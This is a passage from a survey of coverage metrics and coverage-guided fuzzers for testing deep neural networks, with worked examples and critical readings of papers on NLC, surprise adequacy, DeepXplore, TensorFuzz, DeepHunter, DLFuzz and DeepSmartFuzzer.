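MDSA(x) = √((α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ))

Here S is the covariance matrix of the class, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. If one neuron usually deviates from its average by 1 and another by 4, a deviation of 4 is far more unusual for the first.

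Surprise coverage turns these scores into a percentage. The tester picks a maximum score and divides the range below it into equal buckets, and coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a maximum of 2 and four buckets, tests scoring 0.1, 0.3 and 1.7 fill two buckets, for 50% coverage. The tester also chooses the layer and the number of buckets, but the maximum is especially important because, if it is too high, a fuzzer can fill the top buckets with static like that from Kang and colleagues' pixel search.

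*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) introduces a metric of the same name, which measures how widely a test set spreads out within each class in the network's internal representation. The simplest measure of this kind is the average distance between a test's internal vector and the centre of its class. It requires storing little more than one centre per class, whereas, as Vekariya and colleagues point out, the Mahalanobis form also needs a covariance matrix and the likelihood form a density estimate. Dispersion therefore takes little computation, but it shares a weakness with surprise because a set of unreadable images may also lie far from every centre.

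### Why more coverage might expose more errors

A tester can't try every input, so Ma and colleagues propose grouping inputs by the internal states they produce. The argument for coverage is that a fixed number of tests spread over many groups should reach more kinds of behaviour, and so more kinds of error, than the same number drawn from one group. Guo and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind coverage-guided testing in general.

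Inactive neurons weaken this argument because, unlike unexecuted lines of code, they can still affect the answer, and their combined effect can be large. If ten neurons each output 0.4 and connect to a neuron in the next layer with weights of 1, they add 4 to its input, more than four times as much as a single neuron with an output of 0.9 and the same weight. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron coverage counts only the single neuron as active.

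A threshold of 0 largely avoids this problem, but an ordinary test set may then reach 100% coverage immediately, as the ResNet20 figures show, leaving no further coverage for the fuzzer to gain. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) found that the CIFAR-10 training images alone can reach 100% on a ResNet at a threshold of 0.2.

Dividing inputs into groups also helps only if inputs in the same group tend to succeed or fail together. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, doubt that existing metrics group inputs this way. Neuron coverage is so coarse that a few inputs can reach nearly every neuron and miss much of what the network has learned. Finer metrics require huge numbers of tests, and the network reaches its answer in almost the same way on many of them. With either kind of metric, nobody knows whether activating one more neuron corresponds to a new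 way of reaching a decision.

### Full coverage with an undetected error

A tiny network based on Pei and colleagues' red-nosed clown shows the limits of neuron coverage.

Neuron A outputs 2 for an image with a lot of red, 1 for an image with a little, and 0 otherwise. Neuron B outputs 1 if the image contains a nose and 0 otherwise. One output neuron copies A's value as the car score, and another copies B's value as the face score. The network picks the class with the higher score.

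| Image | A (red) | B (nose) | Car score | Face score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Car (correct) |
| Ordinary face | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Face (correct) |
| Clown | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Car (wrong) |

Suppose the test set contains only the red car and the ordinary face. The network classifies both correctly, and with a threshold of 0.5 the two tests activate all four neurons. Accuracy and neuron coverage are both 100%, but the tests miss the network's error on clowns.

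Adding the clown to the test set would not raise neuron coverage at any threshold, or k-multisection, boundary or strong activation coverage, because each neuron has already produced the same value on another test. Top-1 coverage is already full, and the clown's most active neurons, A and the car score, form the same pattern as the red car's, so it adds no new pattern. These metrics miss the fault because it depends on a combination of neuron values, while they measure each neuron separately or cover only the most active ones.

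Some metrics count combinations of neurons. *Themis* (2024) describes one, DeepCT, which measures combinations within a layer. A version that checked every pair of on and off states would count the clown as new coverage, since no earlier test had A and B active together. But the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. A layer of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs, each with four on-off states, which makes 79,600 targets. Groups of three make about 10.5 million. Checking every group of ten is impractical, so no such metric can cover a fault that depends on ten neurons.

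Another approach adapts modified condition/decision coverage, a standard for safety-critical software, to neural networks. Usman and colleagues explain that it requires tests in which a change in one neuron, while the others in its layer stay the same, affects a neuron in the next layer. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that one version of this metric, sign-sign coverage, is stricter than neuron coverage. However, a stricter metric may not reveal more faults if its extra requirements are unrelated to them.

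Xie and colleagues try to tie coverage to the network's decision. They work backwards from its answer to find the neurons in each layer that contributed most to it, and call these the critical decision path. Coverage rises when a test takes a path unlike those of the training data, or a familiar path with different neuron outputs. When they masked the neurons on the path, the prediction changed 98.9% of the time on average, which is good evidence that the method finds neurons that matter. But in the tiny network, only A contributes to the car score, so the clown takes the same path as the red car.

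Surprise coverage does better, but it can still miss the clown. The clown's trace, (2, 1), is 1 away from the red car's, (2, 0), which is √5 away from the ordinary face's. The clown's distance-based surprise is 1/√5, or about 0.45, while both training images score 0. With narrow enough buckets, the clown would fill a new one. But a slightly red car, with trace (1, 0), also scores 0.45, so if the tester has already tried that harmless image, the clown adds no coverage. Reducing a trace to one number discards the direction in which an input is unusual, and the fault may lie in only one direction.

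### Neural Coverage and its eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues trace the weaknesses of earlier metrics to a shared mistake. Those metrics treat each neuron as a separate unit, like a line of code, or cut a continuous output into a few discrete states. In a real network, the neurons in a layer respond together, and their joint pattern carries the information. An input can leave every neuron within its usual range and still produce a combination that almost never occurred in training. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose that a coverage metric should meet eight requirements:

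1. It describes a neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It captures correlations between neurons.
3. It analyses how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It takes into account which regions of that distribution are dense and which are sparse.
5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. A program can compute it with matrix operations, which run fast on modern hardware.
7. A program can update it cheaply when a new test arrives.
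8. It preferably has no settings for the tester to choose.

Their metric, Neural Coverage (NLC), is the only one in their comparison that meets all eight requirements. They wrote the list to motivate its design, so this is unsurprising, but several of the requirements address real problems. For example, a metric without settings avoids the arbitrary thresholds that make neuron coverage hard to interpret.

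NLC starts from the variance of each neuron, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. It adds the covariance of each pair of neurons, the average product of their deviations, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC(layer) = (1 / m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

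In the three-neuron example, the first two inputs give variances of 0.1225, 0.0625 and 0, and neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of −0.0875. Adding the variances and twice the absolute value of the covariance gives 0.36, and dividing by 9 gives an NLC of 0.04. The mutant with an output of 1.2 raises the NLC to about 0.047. NLC depends on the size of the change, whereas boundary coverage would rise by the same amount for an output of 1.01 or 100.

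Yuan and colleagues tested whether NLC reflects the diversity of a test set by making thousands of copies of 100 test images with slight random noise. They reasoned that a good metric should score the full set of real images higher than these near-duplicates. With ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the 10,000 real images raised k-multisection coverage (k = 10) by 8.89 percentage points over the training data, while 10,000 noisy copies raised it by 40.01. NLC rose by 1.03 for the real images and only 0.05 for the copies. A set of 100,000 copies had an NLC score between the two, as they expected, and NLC was the only metric to produce the expected order on every image and text classifier they tried.

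A second experiment used adversarial images, which gradient-based attacks had altered so that the network misclassified them. On ResNet50, NLC rose by 22.9 for a set made with PGD and by 1.0 for the ordinary test images, while neuron coverage was higher for the ordinary images. Boundary coverage and distance-based surprise coverage, like NLC, were higher for the adversarial images. Yuan and colleagues suspected that these two metrics were higher because of the unusual pixels rather than the errors, so they perturbed 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers. For the PGD version of this set, NLC rose by only 0.20 on ResNet50, but distance-based surprise coverage filled 463 new buckets, compared with 146 for the full test set of 10,000 images.

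These results are evidence that a metric based on the joint distribution of outputs can ignore some of the noise that inflates older metrics. The noisy-copy experiment is the most persuasive, because few testers would prefer 10,000 near-duplicates to 10,000 different photographs. However, the experiments assume that the correct ranking of test sets is known in advance.

### The critique of NLC

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage metric. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise adequacy, a competitor of NLC, but readers can check most of the argument with simple arithmetic.

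Their main objection concerns monotonicity, the property that adding a test never lowers the score. A line of code stays covered once it has run, but variance can fall as tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. If two more give +5 and −5, it drops to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite. Repeating a test can also lower the score, as in the three-neuron example, where running the first input a second time lowers NLC from 0.04 to about 0.036.

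Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem, so they update NLC only when a new test raises it. This keeps the score from falling but makes it depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and adding +5 and −5 doesn't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling each test set 20 times. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest for three networks on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Variation of this size would not overturn the result with the noisy copies, where the scores differed by a factor of 20 on ResNet50. But it could easily reverse the ranking of two similar test sets, and a developer's test sets from last month and this month are likely to be similar.

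The update rule can also discard the most valuable test. In the tiny network, the red car and the ordinary face give NLC a total of about 1.13 over the two layers. Adding the clown lowers the total to 0.78, so a fuzzer guided by NLC would not keep it as a seed. The total falls because A and B were perfectly opposed on the first two images, which made their covariance large, and the clown weakens that relationship by activating both. NLC was meant to capture correlations between neurons, but its formula adds up their absolute size, so an input that breaks a correlation can reduce the score.

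NLC also has no maximum. On the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it rose by 1.03 for ResNet50 and by 403.95 for another network, VGG16. A developer cannot judge from either number how much testing remains. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. They consider a maximum misleading, since 100% neuron coverage does not mean that the tests have explored all of a network's behaviour. Kim and colleagues respond that developers still need to know when to stop. They point out that surprise scores have no upper limit either, but that dividing the scores into buckets solves the problem, although it requires extra settings.

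Kim and colleagues find two further problems in the NLC formula. First, it adds up the layers, which lets one layer dominate. The last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network they examined. Reporting each layer separately would fix this, but two test sets might then each score higher on a different layer. Second, the sum of absolute values hides the structure of the covariance matrix. They give two matrices for three neurons, with every variance equal to 4. In one, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of its neighbours, and in the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2. Both matrices sum to 16, so NLC gives them the same score.

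They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread and gives 56 for one matrix and 48 for the other. But the determinant is 0 whenever a single neuron never varies, as with neuron 3 in the worked example, and whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the score would stay at 0 for the first 1,000 tests, giving a fuzzer no guidance during that time.

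Kim and colleagues reject the assumption that a set of adversarial images should have higher coverage than ordinary test images. In ordinary software, a single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a full suite of passing tests. Kim and colleagues also challenge the idea that perturbed images are worthless if the network still classifies them correctly. Using 101 deliberately altered models as stand-ins for real faults, they found that such images exposed 46 of the models, slightly more than the 44 exposed by ordinary test images. However, they appear to have perturbed the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues perturbed a tenth of it, so the comparison does not directly refute the original ranking.

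Their argument about diversity is weaker. They show that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produce nearly the same average distribution of neuron outputs as the full test set. By another measure, 40 well-chosen images can represent all 10,000. These results confirm that diversity depends on how it is measured. But a measure that cannot distinguish 40 images from 10,000 may be too coarse to detect what the other 9,960 add.

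Kim and colleagues do accept the design of one experiment, in which Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide a fuzzer. On CIFAR-10, 8,716 of the 10,000 mutants that the NLC-guided fuzzer kept caused errors, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random fuzzing. On ImageNet, the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. The comparison favours NLC because the guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutants before keeping one, while the random fuzzer kept the first it made, a difference that neither group discusses. The two fuzzers may therefore have made very different numbers of attempts to produce the same number of kept mutants.

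The errors are also uncertain, because a mutated image may no longer match its original label. The guided fuzzer limited how much each mutant could differ from its parent, but in the published algorithm the parent may also be a mutant, so changes can build up over generations. The random fuzzer had no limit. Yuan and colleagues used automatic scores to judge how natural the images looked, and NLC did best on these, but they did not ask people whether the original labels still applied.

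## Generators that search for new coverage

DeepXplore uses coverage to choose the direction in which to alter an input, while TensorFuzz and DeepHunter use it to choose which mutants to keep and alter again. DLFuzz does both, and DeepSmartFuzzer uses coverage to plan a series of changes.

The original results for all five tools date from 2017 to 2019 and come mostly from small image models, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger models. But the basic loop is still in use. For example, the baseline fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps a mutant if it activates a new neuron or violates the property under test.

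The developers of these tools reported coverage gained, failing inputs, or both. A tool that searches for coverage can be expected to find some, so the failing inputs are more informative, provided that the baseline is fair.

### DeepXplore: disagreement and unused neurons

DeepXplore tests several networks that do the same job. It starts from a seed that all of them assign to the same class c. It then picks one network j at random and tries to change that network's answer while the others keep theirs. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron n that no earlier test has activated. If Fₖ(x)[c] is the confidence of network k in class c, and φ(x, n) is again the output of neuron n, Pei and colleagues maximise

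obj(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × φ(x, n)

λ₁ sets how much weight the search gives to lowering the chosen network's confidence, and λ₂ sets how much it gives to coverage. Pei and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1 for the image and driving models, 2 and 0.1 for PDF malware detectors, and 1 and 0.5 for Android malware detectors.

Suppose three digit classifiers are each 90% confident that a seed is a 9. With λ₁ = 1, the first two terms give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the search lowers the chosen network's confidence to 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged, the total rises to 1.4. With λ₂ = 0.1, the output of the unused neuron would have to rise by 5 to improve the objective by the same 0.5.

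The search then works as follows:

1. Compute the slope of the objective with respect to the input.
2. Adjust the slope so that the change will be realistic.
3. Move the input a step in that direction.
4. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the input, record which neurons it activated, and go to the next seed. Otherwise, pick an unused neuron and repeat.

DeepXplore cycles through the seeds until it reaches a target level of coverage.

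The second step keeps the mutants plausible. For images, the tester can limit changes to a uniform shift in brightness, edits inside one small rectangle, or small dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components, but may not remove entries or change the code, so the altered malware should still work.

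The coverage term can fail to guide the search in networks that use ReLU, a common function that outputs zero whenever a neuron's total is negative. If the total is well below zero, small changes to the input leave the output at zero, so the slope is zero too. The term then gives the search no direction until some other change happens to activate the neuron.

Pei and colleagues compared equal numbers of inputs from DeepXplore, a gradient-based attack and the original test set. On average, DeepXplore's inputs covered 33.2% more neurons than the attack's and 34.4% more than the test images. The test images were unaltered, so this comparison does not show that DeepXplore covers more than random mutation would.

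DeepXplore also reached 100% neuron coverage on each digit classifier in under eight seconds, starting from nine seeds. This figure excludes the fully connected layers, where Pei and colleagues found some neurons very hard to activate. The speed is impressive, but it means that neuron coverage soon can't guide the search any further.

From 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 inputs on which the digit classifiers disagreed, between 1,969 and 1,996 for the ImageNet classifiers, and 2,000 for every Android malware detector. Pei and colleagues give no baseline for these counts, so we can't tell whether random brightness changes would have found nearly as many.

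"DeepXplore: Automated Whitebox Testing of Deep Learning Systems" measured the effect of the coverage term by comparing results without it (λ₂ = 0) and with it (λ₂ = 1). The comparison used three runs on MNIST, each with 2,000 random seeds, and a neuron coverage threshold of 0.25.

| Run | Neuron coverage, term off | Neuron coverage, term on | Failing inputs, term off | Failing inputs, term on | Distance from seed, term off | Distance from seed, term on |
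|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

Switching on the coverage term raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of failing inputs by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade. They argue that a tester can inflate the number of failures by making tiny changes to one failing image, while the coverage term directs the search towards more diverse failures.

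The first half of that argument is right, but their measure of diversity does not support the second half. It adds up the pixel differences between each failing image and its seed, so it measures how much the image changed, not how many kinds of failure the tool found. In this experiment DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the whole image, so a greater distance means a greater change in brightness. Two digits that fail for the same reason can easily differ in how much their brightness changed.

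Giving the coverage term more weight also slowed the search. Pei and colleagues timed how long DeepXplore took to find its first failing input with the weight, λ₂, set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The time rose with every increase on all five datasets, going from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST. They did not include λ₂ = 0 in this comparison.

### TensorFuzz: distance from every earlier activation

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) wanted *TensorFuzz* to work more like AFL, a fuzzer for ordinary software. They doubted that neuron coverage could guide it, because 25 random MNIST images can bring a digit classifier close to 100% coverage. They also objected that neuron coverage treats each neuron separately.

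TensorFuzz instead stores a whole vector of activations for each input in its pool. If a(x) is the vector for input x, the tool keeps a mutant x′ when

‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ > L for every stored x

where L is a distance that the tester chooses. It is enough to find the nearest stored vector and check that one. An exact search would become slow as the pool grew, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate method, which may overlook the true nearest neighbour and occasionally keep a mutant that is not new. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into confidences, or the layer just before them.

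This test would keep the clown from the tiny network in the last section if L were small enough. The clown's vector for neurons A and B is (2, 1), and the nearest earlier vector is the red car's, (2, 0), at a distance of 1. With L = 0.5, TensorFuzz would keep the clown, even if the pool already contained the slightly red car, (1, 0), which made the clown count as familiar under surprise coverage. With L = 1, it would discard the clown.

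The choice of L therefore matters, and the right value depends on the network. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) found the original threshold so small for its MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that every small mutation counted as new coverage. A fuzzer with such a threshold keeps every mutated input, so coverage no longer guides the search. The paper instead used values from 3² for a CIFAR-10 network to 30² for LeNet-1.

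TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise, optionally with a limit on how far any pixel may move from the original seed. To choose what to mutate next, it favours recent additions. If input k entered the pool at time tₖ, the probability of choosing it at time t is

p(k, t) = exp(tₖ − t) / Σᵢ exp(tᵢ − t)

If three inputs arrived at times 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities of being selected are 9%, 24% and 67%. Odena and Goodfellow explain that a recent input is more likely to lead to new coverage. They say this advantage fades with time, but the current time, t, appears in every term of their formula and cancels out, so the newest input keeps its advantage until another one arrives, however many times the fuzzer has already tried it. Uniform random selection also worked acceptably in their tests, but more slowly.

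Odena and Goodfellow plot how the input pool grew during fuzzing but do not compare its coverage with another tool's. Their coverage metric has no maximum, so coverage cannot be reported as a percentage.

The first TensorFuzz experiment tested for numerical errors, specifically NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero times infinity. It used an MNIST classifier trained with a deliberately unsafe version of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of a confidence, and that logarithm becomes infinite if the confidence rounds to zero. The classifier reached 98% validation accuracy, and no MNIST image caused a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an input that caused one in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

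A NaN is an unusually good oracle because it is a fault whatever the image shows. Odena and Goodfellow add that a gradient-based search might not help find one, since there is no simple way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN. That is true in general but seems too pessimistic for this fault, because a gradient-based attack that raises the loss pushes the confidence in the correct class towards zero, which the unsafe logarithm cannot handle.

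**Disagreements after rounding.** Developers often quantize a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits, so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow trained a second MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then searched around individual test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found disagreements for 70% of the images it tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

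This result is stronger than that of the NaN experiment because nobody planted the fault. It shows that a test set can miss every difference between two versions of a model, but not that the 16-bit version is less accurate. Rounding changes the class scores only slightly, so the two versions are most likely to disagree on images where the leading classes are almost tied, and the 32-bit version may well be the wrong one there.

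TensorFuzz's third experiment used a small language model that generates Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. TensorFuzz changed characters in the opening text and tracked the model's internal state after it had processed that text. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search got it to produce one. Both methods also made the model repeat words. Odena and Goodfellow ran each method only once, so the gap could partly be due to chance.

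The published version, *TensorFuzz* (2019), added property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that a function should obey and the tool searches for inputs that break it. Odena, Olsson and colleagues used this method to find broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories.

### DeepHunter: a queue of passing mutants

DeepHunter combines an AFL-style loop with the image transformations and the limits on change described earlier. The tester chooses the metric from five options: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and top-k coverage. In simplified form, the loop is:

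```
queue    ← seeds that the model classifies correctly
covered  ← everything that these seeds cover
failures ← empty list

repeat until the budget runs out:
    s ← choose a seed from the queue
    uses(s) ← uses(s) + 1
    for each mutant m made from s, within the limits on change:
        if model(m) ≠ label(s):
            add m to failures
        else if m covers something not in covered:
            add m to queue, with the label of s
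            add what m covers to covered
```

The fuzzer stores coverage as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each neuron or each section of a neuron's range. For a network of 148 neurons, the list has 148 entries for neuron coverage and 148,000 for k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron. The fuzzer adds a mutant to the queue if it turns at least one zero into a one.

DeepHunter never adds failing mutants to its queue, so it does not spend time making variants of an image that already fails. Xie and colleagues suggest rerunning the passing mutants in the queue after a model update, to check whether the model now gets any of them wrong.

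For choosing seeds, Xie and colleagues proposed a rule that favours those the fuzzer has used least. They introduced it in *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an early version of the DeepHunter paper, where it applies to batches of seeds. If f(s) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen s, then

- P(s) = 1 − f(s)/γ, when f(s) < (1 − pₘᵢₙ) × γ;
- P(s) = pₘᵢₙ, otherwise.

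The tester sets γ, which controls how quickly the probability falls, and pₘᵢₙ, its lowest value. With γ = 20 and pₘᵢₙ = 0.2, the probability is 1 for a new seed, 0.75 after 5 uses, 0.5 after 10, and 0.2 from 16 uses on. Each value is best understood as the chance that the fuzzer accepts a seed when it considers that seed, since the values do not add up to 1 over the whole queue.

A new seed is thus five times as likely to pass as the most heavily used one. TensorFuzz favors newer inputs much more strongly. If one input arrived five time steps before another, TensorFuzz is about 148 times less likely to choose the older one. This difference affects how many seeds lead to errors. When Vekariya and colleagues later tested both strategies, about 65% of seeds did so under DeepHunter's and 7% under TensorFuzz's.

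Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 2,000 iterations on LeNet-4 and ResNet-20, starting from 500 correctly classified test images. They compared seed-selection strategies, using k-multisection coverage as the guide. DeepHunter's rule and uniform selection both reached much higher coverage than the recency-based strategies of TensorFuzz and DeepTest. Xie and colleagues were surprised that random testing, which used no coverage guidance, also beat those two strategies. A likely reason is that random testing drew on many seeds, while the other two repeatedly selected a few recent ones.

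**Failing inputs.** On LeNet-4, the number of errors varied with the metric that guided the search. All the guided runs here used the rule that favours less-used seeds:

| Guiding metric | Failing inputs |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 2,032 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,858 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,743 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 1,124 |
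| None (random testing) | 390 |

Neuron coverage, the simplest of the five metrics, led to more than five times as many failing inputs as random testing. K-multisection coverage, the finest metric, did worst of the five but still led to nearly three times as many as random testing. Measuring the network's activity in more detail therefore did not improve the search.

Seed selection mattered about as much as the metric. With neuron coverage as the guide, DeepHunter's selection rule led to 2,096 failing inputs, only about 3% more than the 2,030 from choosing seeds uniformly at random. TensorFuzz's strategy led to 680 and DeepTest's to 677. Most of DeepHunter's advantage over these two came from not concentrating on recent mutants.

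The comparison with random testing is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues do not explain how the random version managed its queue. A guided fuzzer keeps some mutants and alters them again, so changes accumulate until they reach DeepHunter's limits. If the random version altered only the 500 original images, its mutants would have stayed closer to those images and failed less often, regardless of any benefit from coverage guidance. The same doubt applies to the random searches in the TensorFuzz experiments. Accumulated change is probably not the whole explanation, since the recency-based strategies favour the most altered mutants and still did much worse than uniform selection. But a better control would have kept a random selection of the mutants that passed, at the same rate as the guided fuzzer, to isolate the effect of choosing them by coverage.

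The counts also do not measure how many different weaknesses the tool found. The 500 seeds produced 2,096 failing inputs, an average of more than four per seed, and mutants of the same seed may well fail for the same reason.

In the full 2019 paper, Xie and colleagues report that DeepHunter outperformed earlier tools in coverage and in the number and diversity of the defects it found, and that up to 98% of its mutants kept the meaning of their seeds. In another experiment, they used DeepHunter to look for errors that quantization introduces. Metrics that reward unusually high or low neuron outputs were useful for this, although they were not the best for finding ordinary errors on LeNet-4.

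### DLFuzz: one network and several mutants per seed

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job, and a developer may have only one. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed this requirement by comparing a network's answer on a mutant with its answer on the original image. Their objective is

obj = Σᵢ cᵢ − c + λ × Σⱼ nⱼ

Here c is the network's confidence in its original answer, the cᵢ are its confidences in the next most likely classes, and the nⱼ are the outputs of neurons that DLFuzz selects to activate. By default, DLFuzz uses four of these classes and ten neurons. DeepXplore searches for inputs on which two networks differ, while DLFuzz pushes the image directly towards one network's boundary between the original class and the next most likely ones.

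DLFuzz also keeps a short list of mutants for each image. A mutant joins the list if it raises coverage by enough and stays very close to the original, and DLFuzz then climbs again from there. The required coverage gain shrinks over time because new coverage becomes harder to find. (The printed pseudocode saves a mutant as a failure when its class has not changed, but the text makes clear that the opposite is meant.)

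The developers tried four ways of choosing target neurons: those that past tests had activated often, those they had activated rarely, those with the largest weights, and those close to the threshold. All four performed similarly, though targeting the often-activated neurons did slightly better. This is odd for a tool meant to reach unexplored parts of a network, and it suggests that the choice of neuron had little influence on the search.

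DLFuzz achieved 1.10% to 5.59% higher neuron coverage than DeepXplore on average, depending on the network. The comparison used 20 random images for each of six networks, three for MNIST and three for ImageNet.

**Failing inputs.** On average, DLFuzz generated more than four times as many failing inputs as DeepXplore (338.59% more). On one digit classifier, DLFuzz found 47 and DeepXplore found 20. But DeepXplore moves on from a seed image as soon as it finds a disagreement, so it can find at most 20 failures in one pass over 20 images. DLFuzz can save several mutants of the same image, and much of its lead may come from this difference.

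Its perturbations are a clearer improvement, averaging 89.82% smaller than DeepXplore's. The developers checked all 366 failing images and found none whose correct label had changed. However, they did not report a run without the coverage term, and the rest of the objective is close to an ordinary gradient-based attack, so the experiment does not show whether coverage contributed to the failures.

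### DeepSmartFuzzer: planning a series of changes

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter choose each mutation at random and measure coverage afterwards. Demir and colleagues thought that a fuzzer could learn which changes increase coverage. Their fuzzer, DeepSmartFuzzer, divides an image into a 3 by 3 grid, picks one of the nine regions, and changes its brightness, contrast or blur. It keeps picking regions and changes until the image differs too much from the original.

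To plan these choices, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a choice of region or mutation, and the reward is the resulting increase in coverage. The tool repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

v + e × √(ln N / n)

where v is the branch's average reward, n is the number of times the tool has tried it, N is the number of visits to the point where it branches off, and e sets how much the tool favours unfamiliar options. Suppose that after 25 visits, brightening the centre has an average reward of 0.4 from 20 tries, and blurring a corner has 0.3 from 5 tries. With e = 0.5, their scores are about 0.60 and 0.70, so the tool tries the corner again despite its lower average.

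DeepSmartFuzzer applies each series of changes to a whole batch of images and adds the best version of the batch to the test set if it raises coverage. If no change produces a reward, the search has nothing to guide it and becomes almost random. This happened with neuron coverage on LeNet-1, where neither DeepSmartFuzzer nor the two methods it was compared with raised coverage.

The baselines were TensorFuzz's public code and Demir and colleagues' own version of DeepHunter, which they wrote because they had no access to the original. Each tool was to produce about 1,000 inputs that raised coverage. The table gives the average increase in coverage over three runs, in percentage points, for some of the combinations they tested.

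| Network and metric | DeepSmartFuzzer | DeepHunter, rewritten | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, k-multisection | 2.91 | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| LeNet-1, boundary | 41.67 | 35.42 | 0 |
| LeNet-4, boundary | 11.50 | 13.15 | 0 |
| LeNet-5, neuron coverage | 2.16 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 network, k-multisection | 1.38 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

DeepSmartFuzzer did best in most cases. Its largest lead was on TensorFuzz's own metric, where it found 205 new activation vectors on LeNet-1, compared with 29 for DeepHunter and almost none for TensorFuzz. However, the tools did not always produce equal numbers of inputs. For neuron coverage on LeNet-5, DeepSmartFuzzer produced 363 inputs within the time limit and DeepHunter produced 86. Demir and colleagues also extended the time limit for promising runs of the other tools but not for TensorFuzz, which makes inputs one at a time and might have needed days.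 This partly explains TensorFuzz's low scores.

Demir and colleagues counted failing inputs only for DeepSmartFuzzer on LeNet-1, with no baseline. About 17% of its inputs failed when k-multisection coverage guided the search, and 18% failed with TensorFuzz's metric. Only about 6% failed with boundary coverage or strong activation coverage, even though both metrics had risen by more than 40 points.

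This ranking of metrics is the reverse of the one in the DeepHunter experiment, where boundary coverage led to 1,743 failing inputs and k-multisection coverage led to 1,124. The two experiments used different networks, mutations and search methods, any of which could explain the difference, so neither result is a good reason to choose one metric over the other for a new model.

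## Correlation studies of coverage, faults and robustness

The number of failing inputs a tool finds depends on its seeds, mutations and search method as well as its coverage metric. Correlation studies examine the metric without the search. Some researchers measure the coverage of many test sets and the share of inputs in each that the network gets wrong, then check whether the two rise together. Others compare many networks on the same test set to see whether higher coverage goes with greater robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the network's answer.

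### Ranking test sets of equal size

Many of these studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order. Suppose four test sets have coverage of 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, and the network fails on 2%, 5%, 4% and 9% of their inputs. By coverage they rank 1, 2, 3, 4, and by failures 1, 3, 2, 4. If d is the difference between a test set's two ranks and n is the number of test sets, then

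ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders match, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that neither helps predict the other. Using ranks suits coverage metrics, because a percentage that means little by itself could still put test sets in the right order.

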